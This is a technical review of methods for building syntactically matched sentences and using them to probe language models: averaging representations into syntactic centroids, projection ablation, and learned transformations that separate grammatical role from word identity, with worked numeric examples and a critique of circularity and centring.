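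Ravfogel's method produces sentences without a consistent topic, but it risks making them ungrammatical. Ravfogel and colleagues note that it resembles Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that redraws each variable in turn, given the current values of all the others. Gibbs sampling normally repeats this many times, whereas their program goes through each sentence once. Each new word has to fit the new words on its left and the old words on its right, which the program is about to replace. For instance, "She wore a pale pink gown" became "She spun a thin olive jelly". "Spun" makes sense with "gown", but the program then replaced "gown" with "jelly".

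Ravfogel and colleagues say that their sentences are, on average, grammatical and similar in structure to the original, but the randomly selected groups in their appendix are more mixed. "Floating town is an artwork of a concrete area contaminated by mud" is absurd, but it has the same structure as the original, a sentence about a lake formed by glaciation. Another variant of the sentence about the gown ends with "and had fried like moses".

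The method assumes that BERT predicts verbs with the right valency, so it wouldn't, for example, predict an intransitive verb where the sentence needs a transitive one. This assumption fails badly in one group of sentences. The original contains "we're not proposing to give rollbackers the reviewer right" (rollbackers are a kind of Wikipedia editor), where "give" has two objects. The five printed variants replace "give" with "quote", "hear", "put", "face" and "detroit". Only "quote" can take two objects, and "detroit" isn't a verb. This is a single sentence with unusual vocabulary, so it doesn't show how often the assumption fails.

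The fixed number of predictions may be part of the cause. Some gaps have hundreds of plausible fillers and others have only a few, but the program always considers 30, including words to which BERT may give almost no probability. Jian and Reddy had a similar problem with determiners such as "the", of which English has few. In an experiment without a word-class filter, they correctly labelled 38.6% of the links to determiners when they used three substitutes per word, but only 7.9% when they used five.

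Other variants read well but have a different structure from the original. "The added English voice-over narration by the vampire ancestor" became "the fixed regular speech described by the German army". The phrase beginning with "by" modifies the noun "narration" in the original, but it belongs to the participle "described" in the variant. The filter should have rejected "described" as a replacement for a noun, so the automatic word-class tags were probably wrong. Even the train ticket group isn't uniform under a strict criterion, because "train" is a noun in a compound and "winning" is more like an adjective.

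Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their experiments without the word-class filter and saw no major difference in the results. This could be because BERT's predictions nearly always have the right class anyway, or because their later analysis, which learns from hundreds of thousands of sentences, tolerates a lot of noise.

### Random words and a parser

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, needed matched versions of 27 English stories, about 4.6 hours of speech, in order to average the representations that an older model, GPT-2, computes for them. They did not use a language model to predict the replacements. Their program works as follows:

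1. An automatic parser finds the class of each word and its relation to its head.
2. For each word, the program samples up to 1,000 words with the same class and relation from a collection of about 58,000, taken from Wikipedia and the stories. To replace "cat" as a subject, for example, it needs a singular noun that is a subject elsewhere.
3. An automatic grammar corrector repairs the resulting sentences.
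4. The program discards every sentence whose length or word classes no longer match the original's.
5. It parses the remaining sentences and keeps the ones with the most similar trees.

Caucheteux and colleagues kept ten sentences for each original. By their own test, ten was enough, because the average representation hardly changed after about eight.

The corrector is needed because the second step, unlike the treebank method of Arps and colleagues, doesn't match a word's own dependents, so a new verb may have the wrong valency. The final step is needed because meaning often decides where a phrase attaches. In "I shot an elephant in my pyjamas", the speaker is presumably wearing the pyjamas, but if "burglar" replaces "elephant", the burglar might be wearing them.

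To compare two trees, the program counts the links between every pair of words in each tree and computes the correlation between the two lists of counts. The correlation is 1 if the trees have the same shape. Caucheteux and colleagues report that it was above 0.90 for 95% of their sentences.

This guarantees less for longer sentences. "I ate the mango with a spoon" differs from "I liked the twist in the plot" in one attachment, and the correlation between their trees is only 0.69. If "My brother said that the cook thought" precedes both, the sentences have 14 words instead of seven, and the same difference in attachment affects only 33 of the 91 pairs of words, each by a single link. The correlation rises to 0.94. A long sentence with a phrase in the wrong place can therefore score above 0.90.

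In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem with a variant of this method. They check each word's subtree, meaning the word and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The subtree of "mango" is "the mango" if "with a spoon" attaches to the verb, and "the mango with a spoon" if it attaches to the noun. They discard a new sentence unless every subtree covers the same positions as in the original. The subtrees together determine every link in the tree, so a single wrong attachment excludes a sentence of any length.

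Feghhi and colleagues also keep the function words, whereas Caucheteux and colleagues allow them to change. In one of Caucheteux and colleagues' examples, "not very happy" becomes "dimly so true", which has the same word classes but loses the negation. Feghhi and colleagues found that their program produced coherent sentences much more often when the function words stayed in place. They took new content words from a bank of 300,000 general statements and generated 170 valid sentences for each original. They then kept the 100 with the highest probability under GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

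Both methods apply a parser to sentences that are mostly nonsense, which a treebank makes unnecessary. Kasai and Frank's parser had trouble with random words, especially when they were objects. If a parser makes the same mistake on the original and the new sentence, the two trees match and neither check detects the mistake. The methods also still depend partly on human analysis, since parsers like these learn from treebanks, but researchers don't have to annotate each new text.

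### Asking a chatbot

Acevedo and colleagues wanted meaningful sentences, which random replacement rarely produces. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 250 part-of-speech templates for English statements of six to ten words, without proper nouns. They then asked it for 100 varied sentences per template, or fewer if it ran out, with a tag on every word. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers" both fit the template "pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun".

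Gemini usually wrote far fewer than 100 sentences per template. Acevedo and colleagues read the output and removed templates that had fewer than five sentences or whose sentences were consistently unnatural. This left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates, or about 22 per template.

They also needed a syntax twin for each of these sentences. Gemini wrote a quarter of the twins and ChatGPT the rest, in batches of 100 or 200. They asked the chatbots for a fluent sentence with the same template and, ideally, a completely unrelated meaning, and told them not to write a script for the task. The average word overlap between a sentence and its twin was about 0.1, or roughly one word in ten. This is low, given that function words could stay the same and English has few determiners and prepositions.

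Requiring sentences to make sense probably also helps keep them grammatical. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used POS templates to study whether models associate a sentence structure with a subject area. They wrote two examples by hand, had the chatbot Claude Sonnet produce the rest, and corrected its output. For one test, they deliberately filled templates with random words of the right class, which turned "Where is Paris located?" into "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The word classes match, since "where" and "quickly" are both adverbs, but the result is hardly an English question. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and meaning are difficult to separate completely. A chatbot that has to write a sensible sentence can't make this mistake, so a coarse template works better than it would with random words.

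Sensible sentences also have a drawback, because a chatbot tends to write typical ones. The five examples that Acevedo and colleagues print for the template above all have a person as their subject, although "it" would fit just as well. In all of them except "We can barely see the stars", somebody does something useful in a careful or considerate way. A similarity between such sentences might therefore come partly from the typical events they describe.

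Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots they used to generate sentences may be biased, and they attribute the small number of sentences and the ten-word limit to what the chatbots could do. They used 2025 models, and newer ones might well manage longer sentences.

| | Ravfogel and colleagues | Caucheteux and colleagues | Feghhi and colleagues | Acevedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
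| Source of the structure | BERT's predictions and word-class tags | Parser | Parser | POS template |
| Sense or nonsense | Anything from sensible to broken | Mostly nonsense | Mostly nonsense, with the least probable sentences removed | Sense |
| Function words | Nearly all kept | Can change | Kept | Can change |
| Length | Same as the original | Same as the original | Same as the original | 6 to 10 words |
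| Number | 6 per original | 10 per original | 100 per original | 1 twin per original, at least 5 originals per template |
| Checks | Word class | Grammar corrector, length, word classes, tree distances | Subtrees, probability under GPT2-XL | Naturalness and a sample of structures, by hand |

These checks can't replace a blind rating like the one Arps and colleagues organised. Without one, nobody can say whether BERT's variants are better or worse than the treebank sentences. But such ratings are noisy. The two annotators in that study agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 for English and 0.58 for German. The chatbot method has an advantage here, because sentences that make sense should be easier to judge.

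### Circularity

When BERT fills the gaps, two words count as interchangeable mainly because BERT predicts both. If researchers then use the sentences to study BERT, they risk arguing in a circle, because BERT's predictions determine which sentences count as equivalent and those sentences then serve as evidence of what BERT treats as equivalent.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that BERT might replace a control verb like "try" with a raising verb like "seem". If a group of matched sentences contains both, an analysis that keeps only what the sentences share will lose the difference between control and raising verbs.

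Replacing words with BERT's predictions can also leave sentences with a shared meaning that an analysis could mistake for shared syntax. One original sentence says that Shapley participated in the "great debate" with someone. In the variants, people join in a "silent discussion", figure in a "coming showdown" and engage in a "modern struggle". The words are new, but every sentence is still about people taking part in some sort of dispute. BERT's predictions depend on meaning as well as grammar, and the remaining words "in" and "with" probably favour verbs of this kind.

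Ravfogel and colleagues reply that they aim to expose the structural similarity that language models already encode, so they find it reasonable to capture only the distinctions that the models capture. This answers the objection about control and raising verbs well, as long as the question is what BERT itself distinguishes. A description of BERT's grammar should group two verbs together if BERT does, even if linguists separate them.

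The reply is weaker when one model generates the sentences and researchers study another. Ravfogel and colleagues ran most of their tests on ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018. ELMo might distinguish two verbs that BERT doesn't, and an analysis trained on BERT's sentences would then ignore that distinction. Choosing randomly among 30 predictions causes a related problem even when BERT is the model under study. BERT presumably gave "detroit" a very low probability as a replacement for "give", so a group that contains it doesn't reflect the distinctions BERT makes.

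The reply also doesn't help with the dispute in the Shapley sentences, because BERT can encode similarities that aren't structural. Showing that a similarity is structural requires a standard from outside the model. Ravfogel and colleagues, and Jian and Reddy, compare their final results with conventional syntax trees. If the results agree with the trees, the sentences must have preserved some real structure, but they may also have preserved other things.

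In Feghhi and colleagues' method, the parser decides which sentences are equivalent, so the method is less circular. But GPT2-XL, whose representations they later average, also selects the 100 sentences. This selection can't change the parse tree, but it can favour common words and familiar combinations. They could easily have avoided this by using a different model to select the sentences.

Acevedo and colleagues have the strongest defence, because their criterion is a POS template, and anyone can check whether a sentence fits it without consulting a model. They also mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and a few smaller models, rather than Gemini or ChatGPT. However, one of the smaller models, Gemma 3, comes from Google, as Gemini does. Large models are also trained on much of the same text, and similar sentences are probably typical for all of them.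 If Gemini tends to produce sentences about helpful people, DeepSeek-V3 may well represent those sentences as similar for reasons unrelated to their template. One way to test this would be to repeat the experiment with sentences from a treebank method, in which no language model chooses the words.

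## What remains when the representations of matched sentences are averaged?

The simplest way to use a matched group is to run its sentences through a language model and average their representations. The average should keep the shared structure, while the effects of individual words mostly cancel out. Caucheteux and colleagues used this method in 2021 to get a syntactic vector for each word of a story. In 2026, Acevedo and colleagues applied it to much larger models, then removed the average from each sentence's representation to see what information was lost.

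### Why the words should cancel out

Caucheteux and colleagues treat each representation in a matched group as the sum of two parts:

h_i = s + z_i

Here h_i is the representation of sentence *i*, s is the part that all sentences in the group share, and z_i is the deviation of sentence *i* from it. The average of *k* sentences is then

m = s + (z_1 + … + z_k)/k

If the deviations average to zero over many sentences, they tend to cancel, and m approaches s as *k* grows.

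To find how fast the leftover term shrinks, let σ² be the average squared length of a deviation. The squared length of the leftover term is 1/k² times the sum of the products z_i · z_j over all pairs *i* and *j*. If the sentences are independent, the products of two different deviations average to zero. That leaves the *k* products of a deviation with itself, each σ² on average. The expected squared distance between m and s is therefore kσ²/k², or σ²/k.

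Suppose that a model has only two numbers per representation, and that the shared part of the gardener sentence's group is (3, 1):

| Sentence | Shared part | Deviation | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old gardener watered the green tree | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (5, 2) |
| The young lawyer read the long letter | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| The tired nurse opened the heavy door | (3, 1) | (1, −2) | (4, −1) |
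| The rich farmer sold the brown horse | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (5, 0) |
| Average | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |

Each deviation has a squared length of 5, so each sentence is about 2.2 units from the shared part. The average is only 1 unit away. This is typical, since the expected squared distance for four sentences is 5/4. For ten sentences, the number that Caucheteux and colleagues used, the expected squared distance would be 0.5, or a distance of about 0.7.

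Ten sentences thus leave a tenth of the variance. Whether that is little depends on how long the deviations are compared with the shared part. The fraction of the average's squared length that comes from the shared part is roughly

p = |s|² / (|s|² + σ²/k)

If the shared part makes up a fifth of the squared length of a single representation, p grows with the number of sentences as follows:

| Sentences averaged | p |
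|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 22 | 85% |
| 100 | 96% |

If the representations of ten sentences were averaged, over a quarter of the result would still come from the particular words. In Acevedo and colleagues' data, the smallest groups have five sentences and the typical group has about 22. Feghhi and colleagues averaged the representations of 100 sentences.

Caucheteux and colleagues saw the average settle after about eight sentences, but their test is weaker than it looks. For 100 Wikipedia sentences, they computed the cosine similarity between the average of *k* variants and the average of *k* − 1. These two averages share all but one sentence, so they would be similar in any case. Even if the representations had nothing in common, the cosine would be about √((k − 1)/k), which is 0.94 for eight sentences. Comparing the averages of two separate sets of ten variants would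 be more informative. If the vectors are centred first, as explained below, the cosine between those two averages estimates p.

### Is the shared part syntax?

The argument requires the deviations to average to zero. This is true by definition for any language model if s is the average over all the sentences that could have been in the group. But the definition doesn't guarantee that s is only syntax, because s contains whatever the sentences have in common. If a chatbot filled a template mostly with helpful people, s would reflect helpful people as well as syntax, and averaging more of the chatbot's sentences would only estimate that mixture more precisely.

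Averaging can also lose structure. Suppose that one of the numbers in a word's representation depends on the word and its role together:

| | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | −1 |
| man | −1 | 1 |

In "The dog bit the man" this number is 1 for both nouns, and in "The man bit the dog" it is −1 for both, so it distinguishes the two sentences. But its average over the two words is 0 for both subjects and objects, so averaging over many sentences would remove it. Averaging therefore loses which noun is the subject and which is the object, though it can preserve the information that a sentence has both.

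Statisticians call such an effect an interaction. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolate it by writing the representation at position *t* of text *c* as the sum of a global average, an average effect of the position, an average effect of the text, and a residual. The residual contains everything that depends on the particular combination of position and text. The same decomposition works for roles and words, and averaging over a matched group discards the residual.

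There is good evidence that the information lost in averaging matters in real models. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied attention, the mechanism through which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. They replaced each attention head's behaviour with its average for the same tokens across contexts. Early in the training of three Pythia models, this made no difference to how well the models predicted text. Later it did, and the difference grew as training went on. Adler and colleagues fixed the words and averaged over contexts, whereas a matched group fixes the structure and averages over words, but both averages lose whatever depends on the combination of what is fixed and what varies. Adler and colleagues list syntactic processing among the things that their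 average misses.

Finally, the average also contains whatever all sentences share, regardless of their structure. The vectors in a language model often point in roughly the same direction, so a large part of s may be the same for every matched group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the average of 169 vectors representing demographic groups in one language model had 0.95 of their average length, so around 90% of the squared length was common to all of them. These inputs were presumably more alike than ordinary sentences. The usual remedy is to centre the vectors first, by subtracting the average over all sentences from each one. Adler and colleagues do this before every measurement they report.

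Centring doesn't always help. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, it raised the overall correlation between the model's distances and survey data from 0.19 to 0.30 at one layer, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested. Centring is easier to justify for matched sentences, because a vector shared by every template can't distinguish one template from another.

### What could be decoded from the average

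Caucheteux and colleagues also checked directly what their averages contained. For each of about 2,800 words in the Wikipedia sentences, they averaged GPT-2's ninth-layer representations at the same position in ten variants of the sentence. They then trained linear models to predict five properties of the original word or sentence from these averages, and tested the models on held-out data.

| Property | From the original representation | From the average |
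|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Yes | No |
| Word meaning, as a standard 300-number word vector | Yes | No |
| Semantic category, such as animal, food or emotion | Yes | No |
| Word class | Yes | Yes |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | Yes | Yes |

This is the expected pattern if the average contains only syntax, but most of it would have appeared even if the average also contained some meaning. If the original word is "cat", the averaged sentences have random nouns in its place, so the average can't contain information about cats, except to the extent that the grammatical position makes an animal more likely. The failure to decode meaning therefore confirms that the replacements were sufficiently random, but it doesn't rule out that the average contains meanings the variants share.

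The result for word class was almost guaranteed too, because the program had chosen replacements of the same class. Tree depth is more interesting, since it is a property of the whole sentence. But longer sentences usually have deeper trees, and GPT-2's vectors carry a lot of information about position, so the decoder might have predicted depth partly from position. On the same collection of web text, Song and Zhong found that the position component was 0.84 times the size of the centred vectors in GPT-2 and 0.14 times in the newer Llama 2.

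### Removing the average from a sentence

Acevedo and colleagues went a step further and removed the average. They call the average of a matched group a syntactic centroid. If X is the representation of a sentence and S is the centroid of its POS template, the ablated representation is

X − (X · S / |S|²) S

The term after the minus sign is the projection of X on S, the part of X that lies along S. Subtracting it leaves the ablated vector, which is at right angles to S. For example, suppose a fifth sentence has the representation (2, −1) and S is the centroid (4, 1) from the table of four sentences. The projection is 7/17 of the centroid, or about (1.65, 0.41), and the ablated vector is about (0.35, −1.41).

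They had good reason not to subtract the whole centroid, because subtracting a vector from two others that contain almost none of it gives both a new shared component. In one of their tests, subtracting the vector of a Spanish translation from those of an English sentence and its paraphrase made the two look much more alike in early layers, where the translation had little to do with either. Removing only the projection onto the translation's vector had hardly any effect there.

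For each original sentence, they remove a centroid computed from the syntax twins, and for each twin, they remove one computed from the originals, so no sentence contributes to the centroid they remove from it.

To do the same for meaning, Acevedo and colleagues translated each sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They averaged the representations of the six translations to get the sentence's semantic centroid. They then tested the centroid's effect on pairs of English paraphrases with different structures, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". The average does not include the representation of either English sentence.

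A sentence has several tokens, so the study had to combine their vectors into one. It either put the last few vectors end to end (concatenation), which preserves word order, or averaged them, which doesn't. It used the last six tokens for syntax and the last three for meaning.

### Similarity by layer

Acevedo and colleagues didn't measure the similarity between a sentence and its twin directly. They asked whether the two have the same neighbours. Suppose that among the original sentences, the nearest neighbour of sentence *i* is sentence *j*. They then look up how near the twin of *j* is to the twin of *i*, as a rank among all the twins. They repeat this for every sentence and in both directions. With *N* sentences and an average rank r, the similarity is

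1 − 2r/N

If the two sets of neighbours are unrelated, the nearest neighbour in one set has an average rank of about N/2 in the other, and the similarity is 0. If they always agree, the similarity is almost exactly 1. With about 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of about 300. If the model grouped sentences perfectly by template and ignored everything else, the average rank would be about 11 and the similarity 0.99. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore far above chance but well short of what a clean grouping by template would give.

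In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity for syntax twins was above 0.7 in every layer with concatenated tokens and above 0.4 with averaged tokens. The similarity for paraphrases was low in the early layers, peaked in the central ones and fell clearly only in the last. Averaging the tokens raised the similarity for paraphrases, presumably because they express the same thing in a different order.

The earliest layers have combined little information from different words, so their high similarity for syntax must come mostly from the individual words, such as a determiner in the same place in both sentences. The measure can therefore be high for two sentences with the same POS template even if a model doesn't represent which word depends on which. In later layers the similarity may come from syntactic structure, but its level alone can't show that.

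Ablation then had these effects:

- Removing the syntactic centroid considerably lowered the similarity between syntax twins, for concatenated and averaged tokens alike.
- Removing the semantic centroid strongly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. Removing another sentence's semantic centroid lowered it less.
- Removing the semantic centroid hardly changed the similarity between syntax twins.
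- Removing the syntactic centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. The centroid of a random template had a smaller effect.

The smaller Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b gave similar results, although in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dipped.

Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the ablations only partly succeeded, because some similarity always remained. They suggest that their linear method captures only some aspects of syntax and meaning. Part of the remaining similarity may have a simpler explanation, which is that a centroid made from few sentences points in a slightly wrong direction. Removing it leaves the sentences of a template sharing about 1 − p of the squared length they shared before. Under the assumption behind the table of p, that would be 15% for a typical group and 44% for the smallest ones.

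### Two tests of what the ablation removes

Acevedo and colleagues also used two simpler tests. In the first, they trained a linear classifier on the syntax twins to identify which of the 96 POS templates a sentence had, then tested it on the original sentences. In the second, they ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to each sentence and counted how often the right one was in the top three. The scores below are from whichever layer did best.

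| Removed | Template accuracy: DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b | Paraphrase recall: DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
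| Random syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The fall in template accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10, the most striking result here, follows largely from the arithmetic of the ablation. If a sentence's representation is s + z and the centroid is close to s, removing the projection on s leaves only the part of z at right angles to s. Since z averages to zero within each template, this remaining part does too, and all 96 templates have nearly the same average after the ablation.

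*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from vectors, proves that a linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than giving every input the same answer if and only if the classes have different average vectors. This holds for the usual kinds of loss function. A linear classifier's average score over the inputs in a class equals its score for that class's average vector, so if all the averages are equal, no linear score can favour one class over another on average.

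Accuracy would also collapse for groups that have nothing to do with syntax, for example if somebody sorted sentences by topic, trained a linear classifier to recognise the topics and then removed each topic's centroid. The fall shows that the centroids were accurate enough to equalise the averages, but it gives very little evidence about whether syntax is special or how the model uses it.

Two details of the experiment make a collapse even more likely. First, the classifier learned from the unaltered twins, and the centroids removed from the test sentences are the averages of those same twins. Second, choosing the right centroid for a test sentence requires knowing its template, which is the answer the classifier is supposed to find. The ablation therefore removes the evidence for the correct answer and leaves most of the evidence for the wrong ones. This may be why the smaller models scored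 only 0.01, about the same as random guessing among 96 templates. By contrast, the method in *LEACE* applies the same transformation to every vector, regardless of its label.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a non-linear classifier may still recover a property after the averages become equal, so the collapse does not show that the information is gone. One could test whether the information remains by applying a single transformation to all sentences and training a new, non-linear classifier on the results.

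I find the score of 0.85 before any ablation more informative.

The classifier had to recognise the templates in sentences with different words from its training sentences, using only the vectors of the last three tokens. Many of the 96 templates presumably end in the same word classes, so these vectors must carry information about the structure of the sentence's beginning.

The score stayed at 0.85 after semantic ablation, but this is weaker evidence that syntax is separate from meaning, because removing a random semantic centroid made no difference either. These vectors have thousands of dimensions, so removing almost any single direction will leave enough information for a classifier.

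None of these tests shows that a model uses the information in the centroids, because Acevedo and colleagues didn't alter the vectors while a model was producing text. *LEACE* does this for word classes, erasing information about them at every layer as the model runs. A similar experiment with templates would be a natural next step.

### Why the wrong centroid also does damage

As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template instead of the sentence's own. If the ablation is specific, this should lower the similarity between syntax twins by less. With averaged tokens, it did so in every layer. With concatenated tokens, it did so in the early and late layers but not in the middle ones, and Acevedo and colleagues leave the reason to future work. In those middle layers, the fall in similarity is therefore poor evidence that removing a sentence's own centroid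 removes its syntax.

One possible reason is that the representations were not centred. Acevedo and colleagues state that they subtracted the global average before both tests in the table above and before measuring how much of each vector the centroids account for, but they describe no such step for the similarity experiments. Suppose a representation has four numbers, which stand for what all sentences share, the structure of template A, the structure of template B and the particular words. A sentence of template A might be (10, 1, 0, 2), with centroids (10, 1, 0, 0) for A and (10, 0, 1, 0) for B. Subtracting the global average would turn the 10 into 0.

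| Centroid removed | Result without centring | Result with centring |
|---|---|---|
| A, the right one | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| B, a wrong one | (0.1, 1, −1, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 2) |

With centring, removing the projection onto the wrong centroid has no effect. Without centring, the sentence and the wrong centroid are almost parallel because of the 10 they share, so removing the projection subtracts nearly the whole centroid, including the structure of B. Projecting a different random centroid out of each sentence therefore introduces different unrelated structure into each, and sentences that were neighbours move apart. Acevedo and colleagues used projections to avoid this same kind of problem.

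They argue that a vector common to all sentences can't affect their similarity measure, because moving all points by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them. But they scale every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so ranking by distance gives the same ranks as cosine similarity, which change when all the vectors move. The projection on a centroid changes as well.

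The classifier results fit this explanation. With centring, a random syntactic centroid lowered the classifier's accuracy by only three to eight points. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier used three tokens instead of six and the scores come from the best layer.

A lack of centring would not by itself explain why the problem occurs in the middle layers, but a finding by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) in *The Shape of Learning* might help explain it. After centring each layer's vectors, they measured how much of the variation lies along a single direction. In the autoregressive models of the time, this share was highest in the middle layers. If the same is true of DeepSeek-V3, most centroids there may have a large component along that direction, so removing any of them would remove some of the same information. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation. Repeating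 the similarity experiments with centred vectors would be an easy way to start.

### Does removing syntax damage meaning?

Removing the syntactic centroid lowered the neighbour-based similarity between paraphrases but raised paraphrase recall from 0.85 to 0.90, so the two measures of meaning give conflicting results. The rise in recall is unlikely to be due to chance. Each score comes from a single run, but with well over 1,000 sentences the sampling error is only about 0.01. Recall also rose in the other two models, though by only 0.01 in Qwen2-7b.

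Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as where a noun stands in relation to the verb. That would explain the fall in similarity, but not the rise in recall.

The rise makes sense if structure is a distraction in the recall test. A sentence and its paraphrase have the same meaning but different structures, while a wrong paraphrase may happen to have the sentence's structure. Take vectors with one number each for the sentence's meaning, its structure, the paraphrase's structure and an unrelated meaning:

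| | Vector | Cosine with the sentence (1, 1, 0, 0) | Cosine after its structure is removed (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paraphrase | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Wrong paraphrase | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |

Before the ablation the two paraphrases tie, and afterwards the right one wins easily.

The neighbour-based measure tests whether two sentences that are close to each other have paraphrases that are close to each other, rather than whether a sentence is close to its own paraphrase. Shared structure can raise this score. For example, if two passive sentences are neighbours, a chatbot may well turn both into active ones, so that their paraphrases are neighbours too. Removing the syntactic centroids would then lower the score without damaging the meaning of any sentence. The centroids may also encode typical events that a chatbot associates with a template, and removing those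 would affect meaning directly.

Recall is an easy test, however, because the wrong paraphrases are mostly about other topics, and a model can find the right one from the topic alone. A representation that no longer distinguished "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog" would still do well. A harder test would include, among the wrong options, paraphrases of sentences that use the same words in different roles.

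Shared words may also explain why recall remained at 0.66 after Acevedo and colleagues removed the semantic centroid. They allowed a sentence and its paraphrase to overlap in up to 65% of their words, and an average of translations into six other languages won't capture which English words the two share.

### How much of a representation the centroids explain

For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues also computed the fraction of the representation's squared length that lies along each centroid, which is the squared cosine between the representation and the centroid. They centred all vectors first and avoided counting any overlap between the two centroids twice. This overlap was small, with an average cosine of 0.1 between a sentence's syntactic and semantic centroids.

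The syntactic share was larger in the first layers and the semantic share in the central ones. Their sum peaked at about 40%, in the central layers. This is a lot for two directions out of thousands, but it leaves most of the representation unexplained.

The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because an imperfect centroid captures only a fraction p of the part it is meant to represent. If a template's shared part made up 20% of the squared length, a centroid of 22 sentences would capture about 17%, and one of five sentences about 11%. The semantic centroids average only six translations, but going from four to six languages made no significant difference to the semantic ablation, so more translations might not add much.

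Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the rest contains aspects of syntax and meaning that a linear method misses, as well as knowledge that isn't strictly linguistic. It must also contain any information about which word has which role, because averaging removes it from the syntactic centroid.

They repeated the measurement at different points in the training of Pythia-6.9b, whose developers published intermediate versions. Very early in training, the syntactic centroids alone accounted for up to about half of the squared length, while the semantic share built up later. Adler and colleagues found that Pythia models of other sizes make almost no use of context-specific attention early in training, so a syntactic centroid from that stage is more likely to reflect word classes and common function words than anything like a syntax tree. The result therefore does not establish that the model learns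 grammar first.

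## Can a transformation keep a word's grammatical role and discard the word?

Averaging gives one vector for a whole matched group and loses which noun was the subject. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues avoided both problems by learning a single transformation that applies to the vector of any word in any sentence. For example, it should move the vector for "networks" as a subject close to that for "syrup" as a subject, and away from that for "networks" as an object. They trained it on sentences they had generated with BERT, without syntax trees.

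### Training with triplets

The transformation *f* is linear. It takes a word's vectors from the last two layers of ELMo, joined into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and maps that vector to one of 75 numbers. Training adjusts only *f*, not ELMo.

Training compares pairs of words, representing the relation between words with vectors x and y as the difference f(x) − f(y). Anything that ELMo adds equally to both vectors, such as the topic of the sentence, cancels out. The structural probe uses the same kind of difference but measures its length, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues compare only directions. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) later used both, with length showing whether two words are linked and direction showing the type of link, but that probe needs annotated trees for training.

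Each training example has three pairs of words:

- The anchor consists of two words from a sentence in a matched group.
- The positive pair consists of the words at the same two positions in another sentence of that group.
- The negative pair comes from a different group.

With A, P and N for the three differences, the loss that training minimises is

L = e^d(A,P) / (e^d(A,P) + e^d(A,N))

where d is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. The loss is 0.5 if the positive and negative pairs are equally far from the anchor, and it falls as the positive pair gets closer or the negative pair moves away.

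Suppose the anchor pair is "syrup" and "delicious" in "Maple syrup is delicious", and the positive pair is "networks" and "interesting" in "Neural networks are interesting". The negative pair is also "syrup" and "delicious", but in "I bought delicious syrup", where the relation between them is different. In this invented example, each difference has three numbers. The first two depend on the words and the third on the relation.

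| | Original | After *f* divides the first two numbers by four |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (2, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Positive | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| Negative | (2, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0, −1) |
| Distance from anchor to positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Distance from anchor to negative | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At first the negative pair is closer to the anchor, because it has the same words. Shrinking the numbers that depend on the words reverses this. If *f* removed those numbers completely, the loss would reach its minimum of 0.12.

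A random negative pair would usually differ from the anchor in both words and structure, so *f* could separate the two without discarding any lexical information. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained on batches of 500 anchors and paired each anchor with the closest one from a different group as its negative.

This search has a weakness, because two groups can share a structure. Thousands of sentences have an adjective before their object, for example. As *f* improves, the closest pair from another group is increasingly likely to have the same structure, and training then pushes apart words with the same role. This may partly explain why *f* makes finer distinctions than dependency labels do. After the transformation, adjectives formed separate clusters depending on whether they belonged to a subject, an object or a prepositional phrase.

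### What the nearest neighbours had in common

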